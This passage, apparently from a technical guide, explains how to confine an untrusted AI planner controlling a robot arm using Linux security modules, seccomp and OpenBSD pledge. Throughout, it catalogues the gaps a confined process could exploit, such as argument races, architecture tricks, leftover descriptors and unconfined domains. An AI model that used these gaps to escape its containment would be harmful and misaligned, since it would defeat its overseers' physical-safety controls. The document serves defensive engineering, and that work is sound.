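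Unlike the controls on device files, SELinux can also restrict the brake. Wright and colleagues put hooks in the general socket layer, so modules have at least coarse control over every kind of socket, and current SELinux policies have a separate class for CAN. Sending and receiving need different permissions:

```
allow logger_t self:can_socket { create bind ioctl read getopt setopt };
neverallow ~armgate_t *:can_socket write;
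```

The logger can then listen to the bus but not send frames, with no need for a pair of virtual interfaces. But the rule does not distinguish can0 from a second CAN bus, because SELinux checks individual network interfaces only for internet traffic, so moving can0 into a network namespace is still worthwhile on a machine with several buses. Packet sockets, the other way to send CAN frames, need a similar rule.

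### What a neverallow rule checks

A neverallow rule makes the policy compiler stop with an error if any allow rule, including one added later, contradicts it. The rule has no effect while the machine is running. SELinux would refuse the planner's attempt to open the port even without it, because no allow rule permits the access.

That makes it unusually strong support for premise 1. Saltzer and Schroeder considered negative requirements difficult because one must anticipate every threat. A policy is a finite list of rules, so the compiler can check every rule for an exception. But the result covers only the type arm_device_t, not routes to the arm that have other labels.

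The compiler also has to run the check. Smalley (2019), in *Re: neverallow rules*, answered a user who had installed a module with neverallow rules on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.6 and got no warning that the existing policy violated them. Installing a module there does not run the check by default, so an administrator has to set expand-check=1 in semanage.conf. The user found that installing a small module took about 14 seconds with the check and 0.3 seconds without it. A 14-second wait per policy change is acceptable for a machine that controls a robot arm.

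Fedora and Red Hat check such rules when they build their own policies, but those checks do not cover third-party modules. Smalley also described sepolicy-analyze, an Android tool that compares neverallow rules with a finished policy. It took 0.145 seconds to check one rule on Fedora 29. By default it ignores names that the policy does not define, so a rule with the misspelled type "arm_devcie_t" would pass. The -w option prints a warning, but the tool still does not report failure, so a script that checks only the exit status would miss the mistake.

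### Device files on Android

Android applies the same method to a very large number of devices. Every file in /dev gets the general label "device" unless the policy assigns a more specific one, and a neverallow rule keeps almost every domain from opening, reading or writing character devices with that label. If a manufacturer adds a chip and forgets to label its device file, ordinary programs cannot use the chip, so somebody notices the fault and has to choose a label.

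Kralevich (2016), in *ueventd.te*, searched the policy of one Android build for exceptions to the rule and found only two domains that could open such devices, one for init (the first process) and one for ueventd (which creates device files, much as udev does). Kralevich suspected that ueventd did not use its permission and made the kernel log each use, as a step towards removing the permission. The policy compiler and the Compatibility Test Suite, which Android devices have to pass, both enforce the rule.

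He also noted that the rule can't stop a compromised ueventd, which could gain access by creating a device file and giving it the wrong label. The Android Open Source Project's policy therefore lets only the kernel, init, ueventd and vold, which manages storage, create device files. On the robot controller, udev has the same power as ueventd and is one of the few programs that everyone has to trust.

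Other rules protect particular devices. No process may open the memory devices /dev/mem and /dev/kmem, although a few may create or label those files. A rule in a later Android policy restricts reading, writing, ioctl, renaming, linking and relabelling on the storage area used for updates. The rule exempts debugging builds, so a test on a developer's phone is weak evidence of how a customer's phone will behave. The same is true of tests on a robot's maintenance image if its rules differ from those on the robot in normal use.

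Android sometimes lets one process open a device for another. According to a comment in the Android Open Source Project's rules for apps, the system server opens a USB device and passes the descriptor to the right app. A gateway for the arm should not copy this practice, or the similar one in which OpenSSH's monitor hands over terminals.

### The same rules in AppArmor

An AppArmor policy consists of profiles, usually one for each program. The gateway and the planner could have these:

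```
profile armgate /usr/local/bin/armgate {
  include <abstractions/base>
  /dev/ttyUSB[0-9]* rw,
  network can raw,
  /run/armgate/request.sock rw,
}

profile planner /usr/local/bin/planner {
  include <abstractions/base>
  /opt/planner/** r,
  /run/armgate/request.sock rw,
  deny /dev/tty{USB,ACM}* rw,
  deny network can,
}
```

A profile already blocks whatever it does not list. The two deny lines guard against later edits, because a deny rule overrides any allow rule that someone adds to the same profile.

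The profiles are easier to read than the SELinux policy and need no labels, but AppArmor does not restrict a program that has no profile. The planner's profile stops it from opening the port, and a similar profile can stop the logger, but AppArmor has no equivalent of "every type except armgate_t" and no neverallow rule. A diagnostic tool installed later without a profile can open the port if the mode bits allow it. The administrator has to combine AppArmor with the restricted group, the device controller and the network namespace, or write profiles for every process on the machine.

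The gateway's profile also covers more ports than it should, because its rule has to name the real device file, whose number can change. A rule for the stable name /dev/arm would not match, since AppArmor checks the path after the kernel has followed symbolic links. The gateway's DeviceAllow= entry can limit access to the arm's adapter.

### Renamed files, second links and new device nodes

Labels belong to files and paths belong to names, and the two kinds of rule differ when a file and its name come apart.

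| Change | SELinux | AppArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone renames the port's device file | The label and rules stay the same | The rules for the new name apply |
| Someone adds a hard link, a second name for the same file | The label and rules stay the same | The rules for whichever name a process uses apply |
| Someone adds a symbolic link | The target's rules apply | The target's rules apply |
| Someone creates a new device file with the same device numbers | The new file gets its own label, so rules for the arm's type may not apply | The rules for the new name apply |

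SELinux is clearly safer for renaming and hard links. AppArmor reduces the problem by requiring a special permission before a confined process can create a hard link, and by checking that the new name gives no more access than the old one, but this does not help if an unconfined program creates the link. Only root can normally create or rename files in /dev, so the risk comes mainly from installation scripts and privileged services.

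Path rules work better than label rules in the common case where a program saves a configuration file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the original. The new copy has the same path but may have a different label, so an AppArmor rule for the file continues to work, while an SELinux rule may not.

Neither kind of rule is enough to protect against a new device file, so the policy should deny CAP_MKNOD to everything except the programs that manage /dev, as Android does. The cgroup device controller, which compares device numbers, adds protection.

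### Policies written as programs

BPF LSM, part of Linux since version 5.7, lets an administrator attach small programs to the LSM hooks. They use eBPF, as the version 2 device controller does. A program for the arm's port could look like this:

```
SEC("lsm/file_open")
int BPF_PROG(guard_arm, struct file *file, int ret)
{
    struct inode *inode = file->f_inode;

    if (ret != 0)
        return ret;
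    if ((inode->i_mode & S_IFMT) == S_IFCHR &&
        inode->i_rdev == ARM_DEV &&
        bpf_get_current_cgroup_id() != gateway_cgroup)
        return -EPERM;
    return 0;
}
```

Whenever a process opens a file, the program first checks whether an earlier BPF program has already refused the request, and if so, it keeps that refusal. Otherwise, it checks whether the file is a character device with the arm's device numbers. If it is, and the process is outside the gateway's control group, the program returns an error.

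This combines strengths of the other mechanisms. The rule compares device numbers, so it also covers a second device file for the same device. It applies to every process on the machine, whereas a device controller governs only the processes in its own group. It can also depend on conditions that SELinux and AppArmor rules cannot easily express. For example, the program could read a shared table and deny access even to the gateway while a maintenance switch is on.

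The BPF program has drawbacks as a main policy. It covers only opening the serial port, so the raw USB entry and passed descriptors need further code. There is no neverallow check, so a reviewer has to judge from the code whether it is correct. The rule takes effect only when a process loads it, and it disappears when that process exits unless the administrator has pinned it by storing a reference in the BPF file system. Without pinning, a loader crash could remove the protection unnoticed, because the arm would keep working normally. The hook also cannot replace the gateway's own checks, because it runs before the process opening the port has written any command.

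SELinux seems the better foundation for the example machine, with BPF LSM added for rules that depend on device numbers or a changing condition.

### Unconfined domains

On Fedora and Red Hat systems, the default SELinux policy restricts selected services and leaves ordinary login sessions largely unrestricted. The manual page *unconfined_notrans_selinux(8)* describes one unconfined domain whose processes may manage "all files on the system". A planner that a technician starts from an unconfined session might stay in that session's domain, where SELinux would arguably do little to restrict it.

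Unconfined domains get their access through attributes, which are groups of types. If the administrator declares the arm's type with the distribution's usual macro for device files, the type joins one of these groups and the neverallow rule stops the build. If the type stays outside these groups, as in the example policy, unconfined domains have no permission for the port. The rule for CAN sockets is harder to satisfy because an unconfined domain normally has every permission for its own sockets. To restrict CAN sockets, the administrator has to remove the unconfined domains from the robot controller or rely on the network namespace.

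Android also started with broad rules. In an early version of its policy, ueventd was unconfined and in permissive mode. Older Android guidance recommended unconfined rules as a quick start but warned that they can hide problems. A program that is allowed to do everything never causes a denial, so the log has no record of what a stricter policy would have refused.

Many of Android's neverallow rules apply to the group "domain", which is supposed to contain every process type. If someone forgets to add a type to the group, none of those rules apply to it, so the Android Open Source Project forbids transitions between domains in the group and types outside it. Writing ~armgate_t avoids this problem because it does not depend on group membership.

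### Permissive mode

In permissive mode, SELinux logs violations but does not stop them. Developers need this mode because one refusal can hide later ones. If SELinux stops a program from searching a directory, the program never tries to open the file inside, and the log shows only the first problem. But a machine left in permissive mode has no mandatory protection, even if its policy is perfect.

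The Android Open Source Project's *Write SELinux policy* suggests that two weeks is a reasonable time for a whole device to be permissive during development. After that, only individual domains should be permissive, and only briefly. A device that stays permissive fails the Compatibility Test Suite, according to the project's *Implement SELinux*. The project also reports that Android itself moved from permissive mode in version 4.3 to partial enforcement in 4.4 and full enforcement from 5.0.

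Permissive domains are easy to overlook because `getenforce` reports "Enforcing" if the machine as a whole enforces its policy, even if `planner_t` is permissive. Neverallow rules do not detect this either, because a permissive domain needs no allow rule to get access. The administrator should list permissive domains with `seinfo --permissive` before the arm's motors have power. A kernel built without SELinux's development option cannot run permissively as a whole, so a forgotten boot setting cannot put it in that mode.

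### Over-broad rules from learning tools

Writing a policy by hand takes time, so administrators often run a program, collect its denials and use a tool to turn them into allow rules. The usual tool for SELinux is audit2allow, and aa-logprof does a similar job for AppArmor. These tools cannot determine whether the program should have had that access.

*Write SELinux policy* gives the example of a media service that could not open a graphics device because the device had the general label. The rule suggested by audit2allow would have given the service access to every character device without a specific label. The correct fix was to give the graphics device a specific label, after which the existing rules were sufficient. The result could be worse on the robot controller. If an early version of the planner opened the serial port directly, audit2allow would produce a rule permitting that access,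 which the policy is meant to prevent. The neverallow rule would reject it, provided the check is on.

The same guide reports on two Android devices where the manufacturer's additions made up 50 and 40 per cent of the policy, compared with the recommended 5 to 10 per cent. Rewriting the policies greatly reduced both shares without loss of functionality. Almost all the removed permissions were unnecessary, and the project thinks many came from audit2allow. This is the project's own account of two devices, but it is consistent with how audit2allow works.

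Hand-written rules can be too broad as well. The guide criticises a rule that gave every domain except third-party apps access to a debugging device. Apps could already reach the device by running a service in another domain, and any domain added later gets access too. Exclusions are useful in neverallow rules because they cover future domains, but this also makes them dangerous in allow rules.

A learned policy can also be too narrow. If the arm never lost its connection during the recording, the recording won't include the gateway's recovery code, and SELinux may block that code when an operator first needs it. The engineer should trigger faults and emergency stops during testing, and write the resulting rules by hand.

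### Administrators who can reload the policy

Premise 5 is that no confined process can alter the kernel or the policy. A confined process that could load a new SELinux policy would break this premise and could give itself any access. SELinux requires permission to load a policy or switch to permissive mode, so a planner that runs as root in planner_t can do neither unless a rule allows it. A root session in an unconfined domain can normally do both.

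Android's policy of late 2016 had one neverallow rule that forbade every domain from loading another policy after the first, and another that forbade every domain from changing the enforcement mode. A comment in the file described the policy as "sealed". In another version, init could still reload the policy to support updates while the phone was running. This is more convenient, but the administrator also has to trust init and the update mechanism.

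The robot controller can use the sealed design, since a policy change is a good reason to stop the arm anyway. The administrator installs the new policy, restarts the machine and repeats the tests. The policy files loaded at start-up need the same protection, or a process could alter them and change the policy at the next restart. Loading AppArmor profiles requires CAP_MAC_ADMIN, so the planner must not have that capability. For BPF LSM, the administrator has to protect the pinned program and withhold the capabilities for loading and removing BPF programs.

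Sealing does not stop someone who can boot the machine from another disk or change its boot settings. It can also fail if the kernel has a flaw, because a process that exploits the flaw can overwrite labels and rules in memory without making any request that a hook would check. Limiting which system calls the planner can make helps reduce this risk.

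## Filtering system calls with seccomp

Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a Linux feature that lets a process restrict which system calls it can make from then on. Linux has about 400 system calls (Kerrisk, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, 2023), and a flaw in any of them might give a hostile process control of the kernel. A planner that only computes and exchanges messages with the gateway may need fewer than twenty. Blocking the rest leaves the planner with much less kernel code to attack and removes most of its direct routes to an executor. But a seccomp filter cannot protect one particular device, because the information it receives does not identify the device.

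### From strict mode to filters

Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp for public grid computing, in which people let strangers' programs run calculations on their machines. It became part of Linux 2.6.12 in 2005. In this original form, now called strict mode, a thread can only read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. The kernel kills the thread if it makes any other system call.

Strict mode comes close to what the planner needs, since a process can use the descriptors it already holds but cannot open anything new. However, the process also cannot get more memory or wait for input on two descriptors at once. Few programs can work under those conditions, and in 2009 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, doubted that anyone used the feature.

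Linux 3.5 added a filter mode to seccomp in 2012. In this mode, a process supplies its own rules as a small program for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), the simpler predecessor of eBPF. BPF dates from 1992 and originally selected network packets for the monitoring tool tcpdump. Linux 3.17 added a dedicated seccomp system call in 2014. Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH, Docker and systemd all use seccomp filters.

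### What a filter receives

Each time a filtered process makes a system call, the kernel fills in this structure and runs the filter on it:

```
struct seccomp_data {
    int   nr;                    /* system call number */
    __u32 arch;                  /* calling convention */
    __u64 instruction_pointer;   /* address of the calling instruction */
    __u64 args[6];               /* up to six arguments */
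};
```

On 64-bit x86, for example, nr is 1 for write and 257 for openat, the call that most programs now use to open files. The arch field is necessary because call numbers differ between processors and between calling conventions on the same processor. The arguments are the raw contents of the processor's registers.

The filter can read this structure but not change it. It can load a value, do arithmetic on it, compare it, jump forward and return a result. It cannot loop because it cannot jump backwards. Before accepting a filter, the kernel checks that it has at most 4,096 instructions and that every path ends in a return. The filter keeps no memory between calls, so it cannot express a rule such as "open one file and then no more". A process can get the same effect by opening the file before it installs a filter that blocks further opens.

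Arguments are 64 bits wide, but BPF works on 32 bits at a time, so a filter has to load and compare the two halves separately. Many system calls ignore the upper half. If a rule refuses CAN sockets by comparing all 64 bits with AF_CAN, a call with a stray bit in the upper half gets past the rule, and the kernel still creates a CAN socket. A rule that permits only AF_UNIX does not have this problem, because the filter refuses any value that doesn't match.

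### Actions and their precedence

The filter returns one of eight actions. The table lists them from the highest precedence to the lowest.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | The kernel ends the whole process without running the call |
| KILL_THREAD | The kernel ends only the thread that made the call |
| TRAP | The kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which a handler can report |
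| ERRNO | The kernel skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| USER_NOTIF | The kernel holds the call while another process decides |
| TRACE | The kernel hands the call to a tracer, such as a debugger |
| LOG | The kernel logs the call and runs it |
| ALLOW | The kernel runs the call |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call, starting with the newest, and applies the result with the highest precedence. A new filter can therefore add restrictions, but it cannot permit a call that an older filter refuses.

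### Inheritance and no_new_privs

Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and the filters stay in force when a process starts another program. Nothing can remove them, because a filter restricts the process that installs it, and an intruder who took over that process could use any removal call that existed. Kerrisk describes a filter as a declaration that one does not trust the code that runs afterwards.

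Inheritance would be dangerous if any user could install any filter. Set-user-ID programs run with their owner's rights, often root's, no matter who starts them. Such a program may call setuid to give up root's rights before it does anything risky. Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* describes a malicious filter that makes setuid return 0, the value for success, without the kernel running the call, so the program would continue as root.

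Linux prevents this by accepting a filter only if the process has set the no_new_privs flag or holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its user namespace. With the flag set, the kernel ignores set-user-ID bits and file capabilities when the process starts a program, so the program in the example would not receive root's rights. Children inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. Setting the flag on the planner is useful even without a filter, because it stops sudo from giving the planner root's rights if the technician's account is allowed to use sudo.

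### Numbers without the memory behind them

A path is too long for a register. When a program opens a file, it stores the path in its own memory and passes the address. A filter cannot follow that address. If a program uses the same buffer for two paths in turn, the filter receives identical data both times:

| Call | nr | args[0] | args[1] | args[2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open /dev/ttyUSB0 to read and write | 257 | -100 | 0x7f3a5c001200 | 2 |
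| Open /tmp/plan.txt to read and write | 257 | -100 | 0x7f3a5c001200 | 2 |

The value -100 makes the kernel resolve relative paths from the current directory, and 2 is the flag for reading and writing. Neither value helps distinguish the robot arm from a text file.

Seccomp filters have a similar limitation with file descriptors. When a process calls write, the filter receives the descriptor's number, the address of the data and its length. Descriptor 5 might be the serial port in one process and a log file in another. The filter cannot tell which, because only the kernel's table of open files distinguishes them and the filter cannot consult it. It also cannot read the bytes of the command.

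The brake is a partial exception because the socket call passes the address family as a plain number, so a filter can block every CAN socket. It cannot block only can0, because a program specifies the interface in a structure, and bind receives only a pointer to that structure. On 32-bit x86, a program can also create sockets through socketcall, which keeps even the family in memory, so systemd's RestrictAddressFamilies= setting has no effect there.

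A filter can also read the flags in the table's last column. Kerrisk demonstrates one that lets a program open files for reading but returns an error if the program asks to write. The same rule would stop the planner from opening the serial port for writing, but it would also stop the planner from writing its own temporary files. The rule does not work for the newer openat2 call, which puts the flags in a structure in memory that the filter cannot read. Read-only access may also be unsafe, since a process can often still send ioctl commands through a read-only descriptor.

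Letting the filter follow the pointer would be unsafe. If the filter could read the path, it might find /tmp/plan.txt and allow the call. The kernel would then read the path from the program's memory again, by which time another thread could have replaced it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents the ban on following pointers as protection against this kind of race, which was common in earlier tools that intercepted system calls.

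Kernel developers have looked for a way around the restriction on following pointers. Cook's *seccomp feature development* (2020) proposed letting filters inspect structures in a program's memory without a race and without copying them twice. According to the current kernel documentation, filters still cannot follow pointers. Kerrisk's *System Programming for Linux Containers* (2023) lists Landlock as addressing the restriction, but with a question mark.

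### Refusing whole classes of call

Seccomp therefore has no way to express "any device except the arm". It can express "no more devices", and for the planner that is enough if the planner already holds everything it needs. The planner should start in this order:

1. Load the model and its libraries, and start any worker threads.
2. Connect to the gateway's socket, and open a pipe to a separate process that captures the camera images.
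3. Close every other descriptor, including any that the planner inherited.
4. Install the filter.
5. Start reading images and instructions.

The third step is essential because a filter that allows `write` allows it on every open descriptor. If a start-up script left the serial port open, the planner could command the arm without breaking any seccomp rule. After the fourth step, the planner can only compute, read images and exchange messages with the gateway. It cannot open a device file, create a socket or start a program.

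An allow list is particularly useful for software executors because it can leave out execve and the calls that delete files. It also blocks io_uring, whose requests a seccomp filter never checks.

The filter restricts only the planner and its descendants, not the logger or a diagnostic tool that a technician starts from another terminal. It therefore cannot replace an SELinux rule that covers every domain on the machine. The kernel documentation says that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and recommends combining it with other controls, such as a security module.

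The planner also has to install the filter itself, even though it is untrusted. This is reasonable if the start-up code has been reviewed and runs before any model output exists. It is less safe if the model file can contain code, as Python's pickle format allows, because that code would run before the filter is in place. A more permissive filter, set with systemd's SystemCallFilter= setting, can cover the start-up period. It has to permit execve and openat so that the planner can start, and the planner's own filter then blocks them.

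The short filter below blocks ioctl and shared memory mappings, but the libraries of a model that runs on a graphics processor need both to communicate with the driver. One solution is to run the model in a separate process with a more permissive filter and no connection to the gateway, and to pass its output to the planner through a pipe. This filter exposes more kernel code, so the device rules for that process matter more.

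### An allow list for the planner

The following filter is for 64-bit x86 and a simple planner written in C that runs its model on the main processor:

```
/* Load a field, jump on a comparison, return an action */
#define LOAD(field) \
    BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS, offsetof(struct seccomp_data, field))
#define JUMP_IF(test, value, yes, no) \
    BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | test | BPF_K, value, yes, no)
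#define RETURN(action) \
    BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, action)
#define ALLOW(name) \
    JUMP_IF(BPF_JEQ, __NR_##name, 0, 1), RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW)

struct sock_filter filter[] = {
    /* 1. Kill the process if the calling convention is wrong */
    LOAD(arch),
    JUMP_IF(BPF_JEQ, AUDIT_ARCH_X86_64, 1, 0),
    RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS),

    /* 2. Load the call number */
    LOAD(nr),

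    /* 3. Calls the planner needs */
    ALLOW(read),   ALLOW(write),  ALLOW(close),
    ALLOW(poll),   ALLOW(futex),  ALLOW(brk),
    ALLOW(munmap), ALLOW(clock_gettime),
    ALLOW(rt_sigreturn), ALLOW(exit_group),

    /* 4. Opening a file fails, but the planner survives */
    JUMP_IF(BPF_JEQ, __NR_openat, 0, 1),
    RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO | EACCES),

    /* 5. New memory, but no mapping of a file or device */
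    JUMP_IF(BPF_JEQ, __NR_mmap, 0, 3),
    LOAD(args[3]),
    JUMP_IF(BPF_JSET, MAP_ANONYMOUS, 0, 1),
    RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW),

    /* 6. Everything else */
    RETURN(SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS),
};
```

The last two numbers in each JUMP_IF are how many instructions to skip if the comparison is true and if it is false. BPF_JEQ tests whether two values are equal, and BPF_JSET tests whether a flag is set. In ALLOW, the instruction after the comparison allows the call, and it runs only if the values match.

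Part 1 avoids what the kernel documentation calls the "biggest pitfall", which is checking the call number but not the architecture. A 64-bit x86 kernel may also accept calls in the older 32-bit convention. Number 5 in the 64-bit table is fstat, which reads a file's properties, but in the 32-bit table it is open. A filter that allowed number 5 without checking arch would also let a process open files. The filter has to check arch on every call because a process can start a program that uses the other convention.

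x86-64 processors have a third system call convention, x32, which shares its arch value with the normal 64-bit one but sets bit 30 of the call number. The allow list needs no extra rule because a number with that bit set matches no entry. A deny list needs a rule that explicitly blocks these numbers.

The tables can also confuse the people who maintain filters. The 2023 OpenSSH bug report *server thread aborts during client login after receiving SSH2_MSG_KEXINIT due to ssh_sandbox_violation* describes a 32-bit ARM login server that the kernel killed over call number 20. A lookup tool translated the number as epoll_create1, which is its name in the 64-bit ARM table. The report's debugging output gave it as getpid, its name in the 32-bit table, which the filter was supposed to allow.

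Parts 3 and 4 follow Drewry and Miller's *sandbox seccomp filter* (2012), which OpenSSH has used for years to restrict its unprivileged child process before login. The filter allows reading and writing but not creating sockets. If the process tries to open a file, the filter returns an error instead of killing it, because libraries often look for an optional file and continue without it. The filter also doesn't allow recvmsg, which a process can use to receive a descriptor from another process, and the planner should do without it too.

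Part 5 lets the planner obtain ordinary memory through mmap but not map a device's memory. It requires the MAP_ANONYMOUS flag, which makes the kernel ignore the file descriptor argument, so the call cannot map a file or device. The code reads only the lower half of the flags argument, which contains this flag.

Part 6 is the default. This default needs some thought on a robot because the planner may die while the arm is moving. The gateway has to detect the closed socket and bring the arm to a controlled stop, as it should after any planner crash. KILL_PROCESS is better than KILL_THREAD here. According to the Linux man-pages, killing one of several threads is likely to leave the process in an inconsistent and possibly corrupt state, and a planner in that state could continue to send requests.

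The planner then installs the filter:

```
struct sock_fprog prog = {
    .len = sizeof(filter) / sizeof(filter[0]),
    .filter = filter,
};

if (prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0) != 0 ||
    syscall(SYS_seccomp, SECCOMP_SET_MODE_FILTER,
            SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_TSYNC, &prog) != 0)
    exit(1);
```

By default, a filter applies only to the thread that installs it. The TSYNC flag extends it to the worker threads the planner has already started. If the filter cannot be applied to one of them, the seccomp call installs nothing and may return that thread's ID, a positive number. The code therefore checks for any nonzero return value, not just -1.

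It also matters that the planner exits if the kernel refuses the filter. Drewry and Miller's code instead writes a debugging message and continues, which may be acceptable for a login server that has to run on many kernels and has other protections. A planner that continued without its filter would appear to work normally, so the problem might go unnoticed.

### Keeping the list correct

A larger planner will need more calls than these, especially if it is a Python program. A developer can temporarily replace the default action with LOG, run the planner and read the missing calls from the log. The method has the same weaknesses as learning an SELinux policy from denials.

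A library update can change which system calls a program makes even if the program's own source stays the same, because programs usually make system calls through functions in the C library. In version 2.26, the common C library glibc switched its open function from the open system call to openat. A deny list that named only open would have stopped working after that update. An allow list that named only open would have broken the program, which is inconvenient but visible.

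Different hardware can also make a working filter fail. Linux usually provides the time through code in the process's own memory, without a system call that a filter could block. On machines with an unsuitable clock, the same function falls back to a real call. A planner whose filter lacks clock_gettime might therefore run on the developer's computer but be killed on the robot. The kernel documentation suggests testing with a clock source such as acpi_pm, which forces the real call. On 64-bit ARM, common in robot controllers, the filter also needs a different arch value and must list ppoll instead of poll, which does not exist there.

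The library libseccomp generates filters, including their jumps, from a list of call names, so developers seldom need to write BPF by hand. The slowdown from filtering is unlikely to matter for the planner, which spends most of its time computing. In a test on Linux 5.2, Kerrisk found that a filter that ran six instructions per call made a loop of getppid calls 20 per cent slower, or 75 per cent slower if the kernel did not compile the filter to machine code. This is close to the worst case, because getppid does almost nothing.

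### Asking another process to decide

Suppose the planner uses a vendor's library that insists on opening a calibration file now and then. An error would break the library, and allowing openat would let the planner try to open any file. Linux 5.0 added a third option, user notification, in which the filter passes the decision to a separate process called the supervisor. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure:

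1. The planner installs a filter that returns USER_NOTIF for openat, using a flag that makes the kernel return a listening descriptor.
2. The supervisor obtains a copy of this descriptor. The planner should then close its own, because any process that holds the descriptor can try to answer the notifications.
3. When the planner calls openat, the kernel suspends the calling thread before running the call.
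4. The supervisor receives the same data as the filter, along with the thread's number and an identifier for the notification.
5. The supervisor reads the path from the planner's memory through a file under /proc.
6. The supervisor answers, and the planner's thread resumes.

If the supervisor has crashed, the call fails with an error, so a crash does not give the planner more access.

The supervisor can answer by supplying a result itself or, since Linux 5.5, by telling the kernel to continue with the original call. Continuing brings back the race that the ban on dereferencing pointers prevents. The supervisor might read the calibration file's path from the planner's memory and approve it. The kernel suspends only the thread that made the call, so another thread may change the path before the kernel reads it again, and the kernel would then open a file the supervisor didn't approve.

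For this reason, the manual states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call". Letting the call continue is acceptable only if another control would block a dangerous version of it. If SELinux and the mode bits already deny the planner access to the serial port, it can't open the port by changing the path, but it could still open any other file that those rules allow.

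The supervisor avoids the race by opening the file on the planner's behalf. It copies the path into its own memory, checks the copy, opens the file and installs the resulting descriptor in the planner. Since Linux 5.14, it can install the descriptor and answer the notification in one step. The kernel never reads the planner's path again, so changing it has no effect. The manual's prohibition covers the whole mechanism, but the concern about changed arguments applies only when the supervisor lets the original call continue. The design seems sound if the supervisor always acts from its own copy and the planner cannot open files in any other way.

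Supervising calls this way is still easy to get wrong. A signal can interrupt the planner's call while the supervisor is working, and the planner may then reuse the memory that held the path. After each read of that memory, the supervisor must check with the kernel that the notification is still valid before using the result. The current Linux kernel documentation describes a newer flag that restarts interrupted calls, but the flag does not preserve their arguments, so the supervisor has to check each restarted call again.

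The supervisor also opens files with its own rights and in its own view of the file system. If the planner has a private /dev without the arm but the supervisor has the full one, a poorly written supervisor could open the arm's serial port and pass the descriptor to the planner. The supervisor should run with its own private /dev and accept only a short list of absolute paths. It should also refuse symbolic links, since someone could redirect a link after the check. SELinux adds some protection because the kernel applies the same security module checks to a descriptor from a supervisor as to one received over a socket.

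User notification suits programs that are hard to change, and AI agent sandboxes such as Sandlock also use it. But user notification is a poor way to control the arm. The planner can instead send the gateway a message over their socket. When the gateway reads the message, the kernel copies it into the gateway's memory, where the planner cannot alter it, so the gateway acts on exactly the request it checked.

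## Programs that give up their own rights: pledge, unveil and Landlock

Even a simple planner needs a seccomp filter with a long list of system calls, and a library update can make that list wrong. OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix-like system, and Linux's Landlock module offer simpler ways for a program to restrict itself. Emilua's *Software sandboxing* (2025), following a 2009 talk by Julien Tinnes and Chris Evans, defines this kind of sandboxing as a process choosing to give up privileges from within its own code, without an administrator's authority. Firefox, for example, runs third-party plug-ins for copy-protected video, and these plug-ins should not have access to every file that Firefox can read. File permissions are poorly suited to restricting them because they run under the user's own account.

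### Opening, restricting, then reading

A program that restricts itself works in three steps:

1. It starts with its normal rights and opens the files, devices and connections it will need.
2. It irreversibly gives up the right to open others.
3. It starts reading input that somebody else controls.

If the input exploits a bug, the intruder gets only the rights that remain after step 2. FreeBSD's Capsicum, which limits what a process may do with each descriptor, follows the same pattern.

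If the planner decoded a camera image before restricting itself, a flaw in the decoder could give an intruder all the rights of the planner's account. Restricting too early can also break a program, because many programs open files later than their developers expect. A Python program may import a module only when it first needs it, and a library may look up the time zone hours after start-up. The developer has to trigger these file reads during step 1 or leave the program access to the files.

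The planner's untrusted input is images and instructions, plus the model file if other accounts can write to it. The gateway's untrusted input is the planner's requests. The gateway can't give up its descriptors for the arm and the brake, so an intruder who takes it over can still move the arm. Restricting the gateway only prevents the intruder from doing more, such as starting a shell or passing the serial port to another process.

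### Promises in pledge

OpenBSD 5.9 introduced the pledge system call. OpenBSD's *PLEDGE(2)*, the manual page as of May 2026, describes about three dozen groups of operations, each with a name called a promise. A program lists the promises it needs in a string, such as "stdio rpath", and loses access to the other groups. These matter most for the robot arm:

| Promise | What the process may do |
|---|---|
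| stdio | Manage memory, read the clock and use descriptors that are already open |
| rpath, wpath, cpath | Open files for reading, open them for writing, create and remove them |
| unix, inet | Create and use local sockets, create and use internet sockets |
| sendfd, recvfd | Send and receive descriptors over a socket |
| tty | Change the settings of terminals and serial lines |
| proc, exec | Create processes, start other programs |
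| prot_exec | Make memory executable |

Later calls can remove promises but never restore them. If the promise list is an empty string, the only system call a process can make is to exit, though it can still compute on memory it shares with another process.

If a process attempts an operation outside its promises, the kernel usually kills it with a signal it cannot catch. This is acceptable for the planner, because the gateway can then stop the arm. If the kernel kills the gateway, the arm's own controller has to stop the movement when commands stop arriving. A program can add the promise "error" to receive an error code instead, which would give the gateway time for a controlled stop. However, an intruder in the gateway could then try one forbidden operation after another without the kernel killing the process. Killing the gateway therefore seems better unless the arm's controller lacks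 a reliable timeout.

### Passed descriptors, ioctl and new programs

The stdio promise lets a process exchange messages over a socket, but the process also needs sendfd to attach a descriptor to a message and recvfd to receive one. Without sendfd, the gateway cannot pass the serial port's descriptor to another process, and without recvfd, the planner could not accept it. Neither restriction affects descriptors that a process inherits from its parent. A seccomp filter can stop a process from receiving descriptors over a socket only by blocking recvmsg entirely.

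Pledge also restricts ioctl. After the first pledge call, a process can use only four general commands, which report how many bytes are waiting and change how a descriptor behaves. Some promises add commands for particular kinds of device. The audio promise, for example, adds eight, including ones that start playback and set the volume. The tty promise lets a program change a serial line's speed, but also lets it clear a control signal called DTR, which resets some controller boards. A program cannot ask for one of these commands without the others.

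No pledge promise covers GPIO pins. If the arm's enable pin needed switching through ioctl after the gateway had started, a separate process that had not called pledge would have to do it.

Pledge also differs from seccomp when a process starts another program. A seccomp filter stays in force, but by default a pledge does not carry over to the new program. A planner with the proc and exec promises could therefore start an unrestricted shell. The second argument of pledge, execpromises, prevents this by setting the promises that any new program starts with. When execpromises is set, the kernel also refuses to start set-user-ID programs.

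### Restricting paths with unveil

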